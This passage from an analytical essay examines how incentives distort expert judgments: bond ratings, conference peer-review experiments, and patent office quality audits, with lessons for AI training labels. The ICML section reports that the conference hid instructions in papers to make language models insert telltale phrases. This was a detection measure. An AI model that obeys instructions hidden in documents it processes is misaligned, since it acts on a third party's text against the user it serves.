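Gujarat extended the main parts of the reform to the whole state in 2015. According to 3ie, a non-profit that helped fund the experiment, the new rules combine random assignment with a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has since issued national rules that require random assignment but leave the fees to separate guidelines. Duflo and colleagues warned that the effects could weaken after two years, for instance if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

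### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for these ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the four years in between to study how the source of payment affects ratings.

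They compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued from 1971 to 1978. The effect of S&P's switch is

(S&P − Moody's after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's before 1974)

Subtracting Moody's rating removes the effects of the bond's quality and of any economic change that affected both agencies equally. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its ratings may have been biased too, but a constant bias cancels out.

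Before the switch, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues estimate the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if fees influenced its judgment.

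A higher rating may also be a better-informed one. Issuers that pay an agency have more contact with it and may share private information. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) covers the same period and finds that the agencies' more optimistic ratings predicted higher future profits. After the agencies began to charge issuers, their ratings also became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to the ratings of agencies that investors paid.

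Jiang and colleagues show that bond ratings rose when issuers began to pay for them, but the rise was not necessarily all bias. If the way experts are paid also changes what they know, the difference between their judgments under two pay systems doesn't isolate the effect of the incentive. The rise was concentrated among high-fee bonds, which suggests bias, but the issuers of those bonds may also have shared more information with the raters.

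More recent data do not show that one payment model is always better. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared two agencies that issuers pay, S&P and Fitch, with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. They found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. The agencies also differ in skill and methods, so the comparison is weaker evidence about payment than S&P's switch.

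### Buying labels on one's own model

A company that pays experts to judge its own model can have the same conflict of interest as a factory in Gujarat that pays its own auditor. The conflict is greatest when the company wants to show customers or regulators that the model is safe, because a favourable verdict is then worth more to it than an accurate one. The company has more reason to want accurate judgments when it uses them as training labels, but a labelling contractor may still tell the project's managers what they hope to hear to keep the contract.

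*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI companies, recommends barring lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, setting waiting periods for people who move between auditor and client, and publicly disclosing financial ties. These measures restrict an auditor's other links to the client. The Gujarat reform went further because the factory no longer chose the auditor or controlled the fee.

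A company could copy much of that reform internally. A team with no stake in the model's release could assign the experts at random and pay them from its own budget. The company could also check whether its fee for each label covers the time that careful work takes. If a legal answer takes an hour to check and the fee covers ten minutes, the company should expect many experts to skip the checking. The low price of audits in Gujarat suggested that auditors there were skipping work too.

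Back-checks are even easier with labels than with factories, because a saved answer stays the same, while a factory's pollution can change in the ten days between two visits. A second expert can also judge the answer without the first one knowing.

A cluster of scores just above a pass mark would also be worth back-checking. Experts may be rounding up borderline answers, or the model's answers may really be just good enough to pass.

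But Gujarat's back-checkers used instruments to measure pollution, while a developer may have only a second expert's opinion. Comparing two experts' answers won't reveal a bias they share. If both earn the same fee per item and hurry in the same way, the back-check would seem to confirm a wrong label. The second expert needs different terms, such as a salary and enough time to investigate.

Paying for accuracy is also riskier when there is no measurement to check experts' judgments against. An auditor in Gujarat who wanted to match the back-check had little choice but to measure the pollution. An expert who earns a bonus for agreeing with another expert may do better by guessing that person's opinion than by examining the answer.

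Some expert labels can be checked independently. A developer can run computer code, have software check a formal proof, or compare a diagnosis with a later biopsy. Bond ratings take longer to check, because the developer has to wait to see whether the bond defaults. There may be no such check for the quality of legal advice or the importance of a research idea. Without one, a developer can find out whether experts working under different terms disagree, but not which of them is closer to the truth.

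## Experiments inside scientific peer review

Since 2014, organisers of computer science conferences have repeatedly run experiments on their own reviewers. They can do this because they decide who reviews each paper and under what rules. Peer review still has no close equivalent of the back-checks in Gujarat.

### Two committees for the same paper

In 2021 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent a random 10 percent of its submissions to two separate committees, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The organisers assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each of these papers and split them at random between two copies of the paper. Each copy also had its own area chair, the senior researcher who recommends a decision. Neither committee knew that a second copy existed.

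The final sample was 882 papers.

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 99 | 107 |
| First committee rejected | 96 | 580 |

The committees disagreed on 203 papers, or 23.0 percent. To see whether that is a lot, suppose both committees accept papers by lottery, each with probability p. The chance that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is p(1 − p), and the reverse is equally likely, so

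P(the committees disagree) = 2p(1 − p)

The two committees accepted 22.7 percent of these papers on average. Two independent lotteries with that acceptance rate would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1 percent, of the papers. The real committees disagreed about a third less often.

The two committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. Of the 206 papers that the first committee accepted, the second accepted 99, roughly twice the 45 or so expected by chance. Even so, repeating the process would have changed about half of the list of accepted papers.

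The 580 joint rejections include 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews. Those reviews were probably negative, but no committee made a final decision on these papers. The committees disagreed on 26.6 percent of the remaining papers.

Some papers could reasonably have gone either way. Disagreement falls to 16.0 percent if decisions that area chairs marked as borderline count as agreement when the other committee leaned the same way. On 24 papers, however, the two committees unanimously reached opposite decisions. A developer who saw only one of those committees would have taken its unanimity as a sign that the label was reliable.

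The committees agreed least about which papers were best. They picked 29 and 25 papers for special presentations and had only three in common. A developer who trains a model only on the items that experts rate highest may be selecting largely on noise.

NeurIPS first ran this experiment in 2014. Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the conference that year, report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that two committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 percent. The committees accepted 22 of the same papers, again about half of each committee's total. By 2021 the conference received more than five times as many submissions, but the results were nearly the same. The 2014 sample is too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

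Cortes and Lawrence also split each reviewer's score into three parts:

score = f + h + e

Here f is the part of a score that all reviewers of a paper share, h is how generous a reviewer is in general, and e is that reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. The estimated variances are 1.28 for f, 0.24 for h and 1.27 for e. Even after a correction for generosity, about half the variation in scores comes from personal opinion.

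In a simulation with three such reviewers per paper, a second committee accepted about 63 percent of the papers that the first had accepted. In the real 2014 experiment, the figure was about 50 percent. The gap could be due to chance, but the larger 2021 experiment produced the same 50 percent, possibly because the discussions and area chairs' judgments behind a final decision add noise. If so, a developer who asks a manager to settle disagreements between experts may add noise too.

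### What the two committees share

Duplicate committees cannot reveal a bias they share. If both work under the same incentives, subtracting one score from the other cancels b·z(x) along with q(x), leaving only noise. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, a shared bias would be part of f, which they call objective quality. They give the example of two committees that would make consistent but wrong decisions because both choose papers by the number of references.

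Cortes and Lawrence therefore compared review scores with the number of citations each paper had received seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to later publication, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and poor at identifying good ones. However, citations are an imperfect measure of quality, and accepted papers have similar scores, which weakens any correlation. The result also doesn't show why reviewers went wrong.

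To isolate an incentive, researchers need reviewers of the same paper who have different things to gain from it.

### Papers that cite their reviewers

Citations help researchers get hired and promoted, so reviewers have something to gain from papers that cite them. *Cite-seeing and Reviewing* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2022) tested whether reviewers give such papers higher scores. The study covered 1,314 papers and 1,717 reviewers at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference, and EC 2021, a smaller one on economics and computation.

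Each paper had at least one reviewer it cited and at least one it did not. Comparing the two groups' scores for the same paper cancels out the paper's quality, as in the label equation. The researchers used the first scores, which reviewers gave before they discussed the paper or read the authors' response.

Cited reviewers may also know more about the topic than uncited ones, be more senior or have asked for the paper, so the researchers accounted for expertise, seniority and preference. An uncited reviewer may also be right to mark a paper down because it ignores relevant work, including the reviewer's own. At EC, reviewers flagged missing references in 110 cases. The researchers read those papers and reviews, found three valid complaints that a paper had omitted the reviewer's own work, and excluded those three papers. ICML had no such flag, but a check of 63 cases suggested that about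 5 percent of uncited reviewers had a valid complaint.

| Conference and method | Scale | Extra score from a cited reviewer | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC 2021, regression | 5 points | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| ICML 2020, regression | 6 points | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| ICML 2020, matched reviewers | 6 points | 0.42 | 0.10 to 0.73 |

The last row compares cited reviewers only with uncited reviewers who have the same expertise, preference and seniority. This requires fewer assumptions than the regressions, but it uses just 60 papers. The ICML regression still includes the papers with valid complaints, which may inflate its estimate slightly.

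An extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up the ranking by 11 percent on average. Proportionally, 0.23 points would move it up 2 or 3 percent, which matters mainly for papers close to the cut-off.

The researchers could not add or remove citations at random, so some other difference between cited and uncited reviewers may explain part of the effect. People who have worked on an approach may sincerely think better of papers that build on it. The researchers also note that the bias may be unconscious. There is fairly good evidence that cited reviewers score the same paper higher, but weaker evidence that they do so to help their careers.

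This incentive varies between reviewers, unlike a shared fee. If only one of four reviewers is cited, the paper's average score rises by a quarter of the effect. But conferences look for reviewers who know the topic, and a good paper on that topic would often cite them. A model trained on the scores could learn, without knowing who the reviewers were, that papers citing prominent researchers tend to do well, even when the citations add nothing.

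### Longer reviews and kinder reviews

Conferences give awards to good reviewers, so somebody has to judge the reviews. The equivalent for an AI developer is judging the explanations that experts write with their labels. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can judge reviews reliably in an experiment at NeurIPS 2022, reported in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*.

Researchers lengthened ten real reviews without adding information. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract and wrote out the answers to multiple-choice questions, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly gave 458 experienced reviewers and area chairs either the original or the padded version of one review. None of these evaluators had handled the paper at the conference.

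On a seven-point scale, the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. When one rating of each version of the same review was picked at random, the padded version scored higher 64 percent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The largest gain, 0.83 points on a five-point scale, was for covering everything a review should, while the gain for understanding the paper was 0.25.

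Because the researchers assigned the versions at random and kept the content the same, this is strong evidence that length itself raised the ratings. The evaluators gained nothing from preferring long reviews, so their error was not an incentive bias. But rewarding reviewers based on such ratings would give them an incentive to pad. The evaluators were volunteers who knew there would be no consequences, and they might have read more carefully if an award had depended on their ratings.

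Goldberg and colleagues also asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers. They matched 418 pairs of reviews in which the same author had rated one review recommending acceptance and another recommending rejection of the same paper. The reviews in each pair were similar in length, and people other than the authors had rated them within one point of each other. The authors rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on the seven-point scale.

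These ratings could not affect whether the paper was accepted, so the authors had no material reason to favour positive reviews. Authors know their papers better than anyone, and some may have noticed real mistakes in negative reviews that other raters missed. But the gap is large, and other groups of raters showed no strong preference for positive reviews. A developer who lets people rate the experts grading their answers would probably reward generous grading.

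### A test for ranking rivals down

Reviewers who have submitted papers can also gain by marking down competing papers. If they give scores, a researcher can check whether they score lower than reviewers with no paper at stake. That check fails if they rank papers instead, because every ranking has one first place and one last place.

*Catch Me if I Can* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2020) presents a test for this case. It relies on the fact that a dishonest ranking depends on the reviewer's own paper. Suppose papers have true values from 1 to 20, and a reviewer whose own paper is worth 10 has to rank papers worth 16, 12, 7 and 2. The honest order is 16, 12, 7, 2. A reviewer who wants to win might instead answer 2, 16, 7, 12, which puts the closest rivals last and gives the top places to one paper too weak to be a threat and one too strong to beat. A reviewer whose own paper is worth 3 would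 gain from a different order.

The test has four steps:

1. For each reviewer, find the place that the reviewer's own paper takes in the final ranking. Subtract the place it would take on average if that reviewer had ranked the assigned papers at random. First place counts as 1, so a negative result means that the reviewer's ranking helped their own paper.
2. Add up the results for all reviewers.
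3. Shuffle the authorship, so that each reviewer counts as the author of somebody else's paper, but never of one they reviewed. Leave the rankings unchanged and recalculate the total. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the real total with the shuffled ones. If it is lower than about 95 percent of them, conclude that some reviewers ranked strategically.

Honest reviewers would have given the same rankings whichever papers they had written, so their real authorship should look like any other shuffle. The researchers prove that when reviewers are honest, the test raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time. The proof assumes that reviewers receive papers at random and that their honest preferences are unrelated to their own work. But real conferences match reviewers to papers by topic, and many researchers honestly prefer work that resembles their own. Although the test tolerates some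 departures from these assumptions, an alarm at a conference would need careful interpretation.

To measure how often the test detects cheating, the researchers had 55 students play a ranking game and told them to manipulate it. The students played the first four rounds against honest bots and the fifth against one another. The researchers also tried a version of the test that uses impartial rankings in step 1 instead of the other players' rankings.

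| Round | Detection with impartial rankings | Detection without them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% |
| 2 | 57% | 2% |
| 3 | 87% | 16% |
| 4 | 100% | 1% |
| 5 | 9% | 8% |

By round 4, nearly all the students whose strategy the researchers could identify were ranking their closest rivals last, which works against honest opponents. Without impartial rankings, the test checks whether this strategy would also have worked against the other students, who were all cheating, and mostly it would not have. The researchers think the poor result in round 5 came from an unlucky assignment of players rather than a flaw in the method.

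The game shows that the test can detect manipulation, but not how common manipulation is among real reviewers. The test is useful for AI labels only where experts judge one another, for example if a developer asks them to rank their colleagues' answers and pays a bonus for the best. The developer would also need some rankings from people who are not competing for the bonus.

### Reviewers who ask a language model

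Reviewers can now use language models for some of their reading and writing. In 2026 ICML received 24,661 submissions, almost four times as many as in 2023, and tried two policies on reviewers' use of these models. The conservative policy banned them. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, compared the policies in two randomised experiments. In the first, they took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed the permissive policy and moved a random 10 percent to the ban. The conference accepted 27.0 percent of the papers under the ban and 26.5 percent of the others. The average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale, and reviewers were equally confident in both groups.

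In the second experiment, they randomly assigned one of the two policies to each of about 1,900 reviewers who had said they would accept either. For 940 papers, at least one reviewer worked under each policy. Scores under the two policies differed by 0.002 points on average, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 percent longer. In the first experiment, area chairs rated them slightly higher, but accounting for length halved the difference. The second experiment found no difference in the ratings. The higher ratings in the first experiment are weak evidence of better reviews, given what Goldberg and colleagues found about padding.

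In an anonymous survey after the conference, 165 of 732 reviewers under the conservative policy, or 22.5 percent, admitted using a language model despite the ban. Under the permissive policy, 36.5 percent reported at least one prohibited use. The survey reached only a small, unusually committed share of reviewers and excluded those the conference had caught.

A program that detects AI-written text produced bleaker results. Among reviewers randomly assigned a policy, it classed only 48 percent of reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35 percent under the permissive policy. Such programs make mistakes, especially with text that a person wrote and a model polished. The conference also hid instructions in the papers for language models to insert telltale phrases into their output. This method flagged only about 1.5 percent of reviews under the ban, since it worked only if a reviewer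 gave the paper to a model and left the phrases in.

The near-zero effect on scores is therefore an effect of the policy, which is smaller than the effect of using a model:

effect of the policy = change in use × effect of use

If the ban reduced use by only 13 percentage points, as estimates from the detection program suggest, language models could raise scores by as much as 0.071 / 0.13, or about 0.55 points, and still be consistent with the confidence interval. In the survey, 91.5 percent of reviewers under the permissive policy reported using a model, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. If the ban reduced use by that much, the upper limit would be about 0.1 points. The survey included people who had chosen their policy, so the change in use among the randomised reviewers is uncertain.

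Different papers could also do well even if the average stays the same. If reviewers consult the same few models, they may make more similar errors. Duplicate committees in an experiment would then agree more often without making better decisions.

A score in the conference's database may record the reviewer's own judgment, a model's judgment, or an opinion the reviewer formed after reading the model's. One reviewer in the survey admitted to sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". Reviewers who admitted doubtful uses often blamed their workload, the same pressure that leads patent examiners to cut searches short. AI developers pay for expert labels to get knowledge that models lack, but an expert who hurries and asks a model may give them the model's opinion instead.

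### A flaw that one reviewer in 79 questioned

Reviewers can also approve work without checking it. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers planted a flaw in a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. They cite Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, one of their co-authors.

In a talk reported in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity* (Makkuni, 2025), Shah described an experiment in which his team planted errors in three papers and gave them to reviewers from leading AI conferences. One error was blatant, one less obvious and one extremely subtle. Of the 79 reviewers given the blatant error, 54 made no comment on the flawed part, 19 thought it was sound, and one wrote that it looked "really fishy".

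If each reviewer has a one in 79 chance of noticing such a flaw, three independent reviewers have about a 4 percent chance that at least one of them does. A conference would need 55 reviewers per paper for an even chance of catching it. Rejecting a paper whenever any expert finds a flaw, which helped in the model of approval by default, achieves little when experts so rarely look where the flaw is.

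Some of the 54 silent reviewers may never have checked the flawed part, while the 19 who endorsed it apparently checked it and missed the flaw. An overall score doesn't distinguish these two failures. Asking experts which parts they checked would help, at least if they answer honestly. Asking how confident they are may not, since Shah found no correlation between reviewers' stated confidence or expertise and the quality of their reviews.

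Makkuni attributes the failure largely to pressure and lack of time. That is plausible, but the experiment as Makkuni describes it did not vary how much time reviewers had, so it cannot separate the effects of haste and ignorance. A study could separate them by giving a random half of the reviewers fewer papers.

How often reviewers catch a flaw also depends on the flaw. In *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023), the language model GPT-4 found the errors in 7 of 13 short papers. Liu and Shah call this comparable to human reviewers' rate in earlier experiments with flawed papers, so people can evidently do much better than one in 79.

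AI systems have improved since. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could also have scored well. An expert who is good at spotting wrong statements may also overlook missing information, which matters to developers who test experts with planted items.

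### Experts who know the applicant

Conferences and funding agencies often exclude reviewers with a personal stake, but the people closest to a piece of work may also understand it best. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) measured the effects of both bias and expertise at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists score applications for medical research grants.

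Li used data on more than 100,000 applications, according to Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased*, and treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. If closeness brings only favouritism, close applicants should do better whether their projects are good or bad. If it brings knowledge, the chance of funding should rise more steeply with quality, because the committee can better tell good projects from bad ones.

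This requires a measure of quality for projects that the NIH turned down. In an earlier draft, Li (2012) explains that applicants for large grants have to show substantial preliminary results and often publish the research even if the application fails. So Li matched the titles of applications to the same applicant's later publications and used those publications to judge the project's quality.

Li compared applicants whom the same number of reviewers had cited, but who differed in how many of those reviewers were permanent rather than temporary members of the committee. Applicants whom many reviewers have cited are probably better scientists, so comparing them with unknown applicants would be unfair. The study's appendix shows that the applicants Li compared were of similar quality. The comparison relies on permanent members having more influence over the committee's decision.

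Li found that reviewers were biased in favour of projects in their own area but also better informed about them. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* illustrates this knowledge, with funding decisions tracking future citations more closely when reviewers had cited the applicant. The benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias, so replacing these reviewers with impartial ones could make funding decisions worse.

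Citations may themselves favour well-connected scientists. If so, this comparison overstates the value of expertise. Measuring average quality also misses some of the harm. In a summary of the study, the American Economic Association warns that a field that looks like a club may put off students from minorities or rural institutions.

Reviewers don't always favour work close to their own. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* (2016) cites an experiment with blinded review in which reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own expertise. They may have seen more weaknesses, or they may have been marking down rivals. If the NIH reviewers favoured people they knew, hiding applicants' names could reduce that bias while still making use of the reviewers' knowledge. This would work less well in a small field, where reviewers can often guess who wrote a proposal.

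Whether a developer should exclude interested experts depends partly on how many labels it can afford. With n independent experts, the expected squared error of their average score is

(shared bias)² + (variance of one expert's noise) / n

Suppose, with invented numbers, that insiders score a project 0.5 points too high on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1, while outsiders have no bias but noise with a standard deviation of 1.5.

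| Experts per item | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The biased insiders are more accurate when each item has fewer than five labels, and the outsiders are more accurate when it has more than five, unless the outsiders all make the same error because they lack the same piece of knowledge.

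## An official audit of the patent office's quality checks

Supervisors at the patent office check some of each examiner's work, and a separate Office of Patent Quality Assurance checks a random sample from the whole agency. These checks are also expert labels, and the people who make them have their own incentives. An audit GAO published in April 2025 shows how such checks can be distorted.

GAO's auditors held six focus groups with nearly 50 examiners in May and June 2024. They chose the examiners at random within bands of seniority, but participation was voluntary, and a representative of the examiners' union sat in without taking part. The auditors also analysed the patent office's records of quality reviews from October 2020 to May 2024. The office's rules and review records are firmer evidence than the focus groups, which show what some examiners believe happens but not how often it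 does.

### How supervisors grade examiners

Examiners announce each decision in a letter called an office action. Until October 2025, supervisors had to review at least two of these per examiner per quarter, or eight a year. The average examiner issues about 140 a year, so eight reviews cover about 6 percent of them. For examiners at grade 12 and above, the office then calculates

error rate = reviewed actions with a charged error ÷ all actions issued that year

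Dividing by all actions has the same effect as assuming that every unreviewed action was correct. Suppose an examiner completes 140 actions, and a supervisor reviews eight of them and finds a clear error in every one. The official error rate is 8/140, or 5.7 percent, which is below the 6.49 percent limit for a "fully successful" quality rating, so the examiner passes. The examiner would need ten errors to fail, but fewer than 20 percent of examiners received ten or more reviews a year in fiscal years 2021 to 2023.

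The formula also favours fast examiners. An examiner with eight errors has an error rate of 8 percent after issuing 100 actions, but 4 percent after issuing 200. If only eight actions are reviewed, any examiner who issues at least 124 passes, however bad the reviewed work is.

The result also depends on which actions the supervisor reviews. The office's guidance lets supervisors use any finished work, however they come across it. One examiner told GAO that the supervisor let examiners choose, and that they took care to do a good job on the actions they planned to submit. This is one person's account, and some parts of the office expect random selection. Letting examiners choose makes the error rate look too low, but other non-random selection can make it look too high, for example if a supervisor reviews only work that has drawn complaints.

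Officials who had done these reviews told GAO that they usually coach an examiner the first time or two an error occurs and count only repeated errors towards the error rate, because counting every error can be discouraging. That may be a good way to train people, but it makes the error rate a measure of repeated mistakes more than of the quality of the work. An action with five errors also counts the same as an action with one, which makes sense for measuring how many actions are faulty but hides how faulty they are.

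It is unclear how much coaching takes place. A second audit, the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *USPTO Needs to Strengthen Its Patent Examination Quality Review Program* (2025), sampled 65 office actions in which the quality office had found an error. For 51 of them, the audit found no evidence that a supervisor had coached the examiner. The patent office replied that supervisors regularly coach examiners but don't always record it. The sample covered only continuing applications, which build on an earlier application.

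In fiscal year 2023, about 84 percent of examiners received one of the two quality ratings above "fully successful". The Commerce Department, the office's parent agency, reserves the highest rating for "rare, high-quality performance". In fiscal year 2022, the office had made both ratings easier to get by allowing more errors. Under these rules, many examiners would have high ratings even if their work weren't good, though most may well do good work.

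### Checking the checkers

The Office of Patent Quality Assurance avoids some of these problems. Its reviewers work outside the technology centres that employ examiners, and they check about 12,000 randomly selected office actions a year, around 1 percent of the total. They call an action compliant only if it meets all four main legal requirements. The office reports the results to Congress and ties managers' bonuses to them.

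Managers in the quality office can reopen a finished review. GAO found that they had changed the outcome of 41 reviews, not counting technical corrections, and that 39 of those changes were from noncompliant to compliant. The records contained no reason for 30 of the 41 changes, so an outsider can't judge whether those changes were right. The office's guidance calls for a panel of at least three managers, but none of the records mentioned one.

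Patent office officials explained why most changes to reviews withdraw a problem rather than add one. The office has a policy against raising a new problem once it has sent a review to the examiner's technology centre, although it can withdraw an old one. The centres could report errors that a reviewer missed, but that would lower their own scores. The office's statistical search for unusual reviewers also finds harsh ones more easily than lenient ones.

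The Office of Inspector General traced that last problem to the quality office's test for outliers, which looked for reviewers whose rate of noncompliant findings was more than three standard deviations from the average. For obviousness, the average was about 11 percent. If the standard deviation were 5 percentage points (an invented value), the limits would be −4 and 26 percent, so a reviewer who never found an error would still be within them.

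One reviewer found only 3 of 231 actions noncompliant for obviousness. At the average rate, a reviewer would find about 25, and the chance of finding three or fewer is less than one in a million. A test that accounted for the number of reviews would have flagged this person. The low rate could have an innocent explanation, since reviewers specialise by technology and error rates may differ between fields, but the quality office did not check. Eight of its 62 reviewers had significantly low rates in at least two of the three years studied, and it audited none of them.

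The inspector general's auditors also listed the checks that follow each kind of finding.

| Who checks the finding | If noncompliant | If compliant |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's supervisor | Always | At the supervisor's discretion |
| The examiner's supervisor | Always | Never |
| A quality specialist in the technology centre | Always | Never |
| A panel of other reviewers | If the centre disputes the finding | Never |

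About 82 percent of findings were compliant, and the quality office could not show that a supervisor had checked any of them in three years.

### How correct changes can produce a wrong total

Even if all 39 reversals were right, correcting only one kind of mistake can make the overall compliance rate less accurate. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 office actions contain an error. Reviewers miss 20 of these and wrongly flag 20 sound actions, so they report 200 noncompliant actions, the correct number. Managers then reverse the 20 false alarms but don't correct the 20 missed errors. The reported compliance rate rises from 80 to 82 percent, while the true rate is still 80 percent.

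The 39 reversals that GAO counted raised the compliance rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because the quality office did about 44,000 random reviews in that period. Errors that reviewers missed could matter much more. In fiscal year 2023, reviewers found 84 percent of actions compliant with all four requirements. The audits did not measure how often compliant findings are wrong, but if, for illustration, 5 percent were, the true figure would be about 80 percent.

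The inspector general's audit found no fraud, and this result can occur without anyone intending it. Being charged with an error can discourage an examiner, and a finding of noncompliance makes work for several people and lowers a technology centre's score. A missed error causes them no trouble, and an applicant who gets an undeserved patent has no reason to complain.

AI developers can create the same imbalance. If labellers can dispute the errors a checker finds in their work, they will report correct labels that were marked wrong but seldom report mistakes the checker missed. The developer's estimate of label accuracy will then be too high unless someone rechecks a random sample of the labels that passed.

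How the patent office measures compliance also affects how good its work appears. It sets a separate goal for each legal requirement, and in fiscal year 2023 compliance with the individual requirements ranged from 92 to 98 percent. The 84 percent figure is lower because an action that fails any requirement counts as a failure. The office publishes this figure on its website but sets no goal for it.

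Even the overall figure leaves out errors involving double patenting, in which an applicant gets a second patent on the same invention or an obvious variation of it. Reviewers found errors in about 17 percent of office actions on continuing applications, and the inspector general's auditors calculated that including double patenting errors would raise this to about 25 percent. The office left these errors out of its annual performance reports because it considered other problems more important, though it posts the data online.

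### The patent office's reply

The patent office accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations but defended its record in a reply in the report's appendix. It wrote that its quality reviewers are independent and have no targets for finding errors. The number of noncompliant actions in its yearly random sample had fallen 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal year 2020 to 1,984 in 2023, after it gave examiners more time. This would be a real improvement if reviewers were equally lenient throughout. But growing leniency could produce the same drop, and the office had not rechecked the actions reviewers found compliant to rule that out.

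The office also reported that more than 500 examiners had faced action for unacceptable quality since fiscal year 2021, and that over 400 of them had left as a result. These figures are good evidence against the saying that no examiner ever got fired for bad work as long as they did a lot of it, which a former official repeated to Congress in 2014. Quality ratings evidently have consequences for some examiners, even if the formula protects many others.

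Eight errors in eight reviews should also be rare in practice, because the office tells supervisors who find an error to review more of that examiner's work. Yet about half of senior examiners received exactly eight reviews a year. Their supervisors either found few errors or didn't follow the advice.

In its reply to the second audit, the office said it checked noncompliant findings more closely because they mean that two experts, the reviewer and a senior examiner, disagree. Checking disagreements first is a sensible use of limited time, but a check limited to them will never find a document that both experts missed. The office acknowledged that its outlier test was less sensitive to lenient reviewers and wrote that it was testing regular checks of compliant findings, where the two experts agree.

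GAO answered that its audit "does not independently assess" the quality of patents or examiners' performance, and nobody on the audit team re-examined a patent. The audit therefore shows that the checks can overstate quality, but not by how much.

Later challenges to patents are only a rough comparison. In fiscal year 2023, about a third of the patents in completed challenges before the office's appeal board lost some or all of their claims. Challengers contest fewer than 1 percent of patents, and they tend to choose commercially valuable ones. They can also search for much longer than an examiner. In the office's study of such cases, 93 percent of the grounds for invalidity relied on at least one document the examiner did not have. A quality reviewer might have missed those documents too.

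### New checks in fiscal year 2026

In October 2025 the patent office doubled the minimum number of in-depth reviews to four per examiner per quarter, or 16 a year. The USPTO presentation of the new rules lists several changes to the quality rating but none to the error formula or its limit. If both stayed the same, an examiner who issues 140 actions would still need ten charged errors to fail. The new minimum includes enough reviews to find that many, but the examiner would pass with errors in nine of the 16 reviewed actions, because the error rate would be 6.4 percent. Dividing by the 16 reviewed actions instead of all 140 would give 56 percent.

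Supervisors must now also check every first office action by examiners with partial or full authority to sign their own decisions, before it goes to the applicant. This shorter review covers all the independent claims, which stand on their own, but only the dependent claims that the examiner wants to allow. For dependent claims, supervisors therefore look for missed problems and not for unjustified rejections, which counteracts the tendency to let errors pass. If supervisors charge the errors they find this way, examiners could also reach the limit much sooner than calculated above.

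But supervisors need time for all this. According to *As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025), the new rules add to supervisors' tasks while raising examiners' output targets, and some examiners expect quality to slip. A supervisor with twice as many reviews may spend less time on each and miss more errors. The recorded error rate would then fall even if examiners' work had not improved.

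The office has also begun to direct additional reviews to the areas where its statistics deviate most from the norm. Whether this finds lenient examiners depends on the statistic. Grant rates average well over half, so an examiner's rate can be unusually high or unusually low. But rates of noncompliance are so low that a three-standard-deviation rule can again miss lenient examiners. If most examiners in a field approve too much, an outlier test may flag the careful one.

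In April 2026 the office announced that it was exceeding all its quality compliance targets for the year while reducing its backlog, as Zuhn (2026) reports on the blog Patent Docs. GAO reissued its audit with the office's reply in September 2025. GAO's web page for the audit lists all eight recommendations as open, including the one to recheck an appropriate number of compliant findings.

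## Models trained on the records of examiners, reviewers and code maintainers

Patent offices and some conferences publish their experts' judgments, which AI developers already use as labels. These developers did not hire the experts and can't change their deadlines or pay, so the training data includes any incentive bias in the records.

### Citations as labels for patent search

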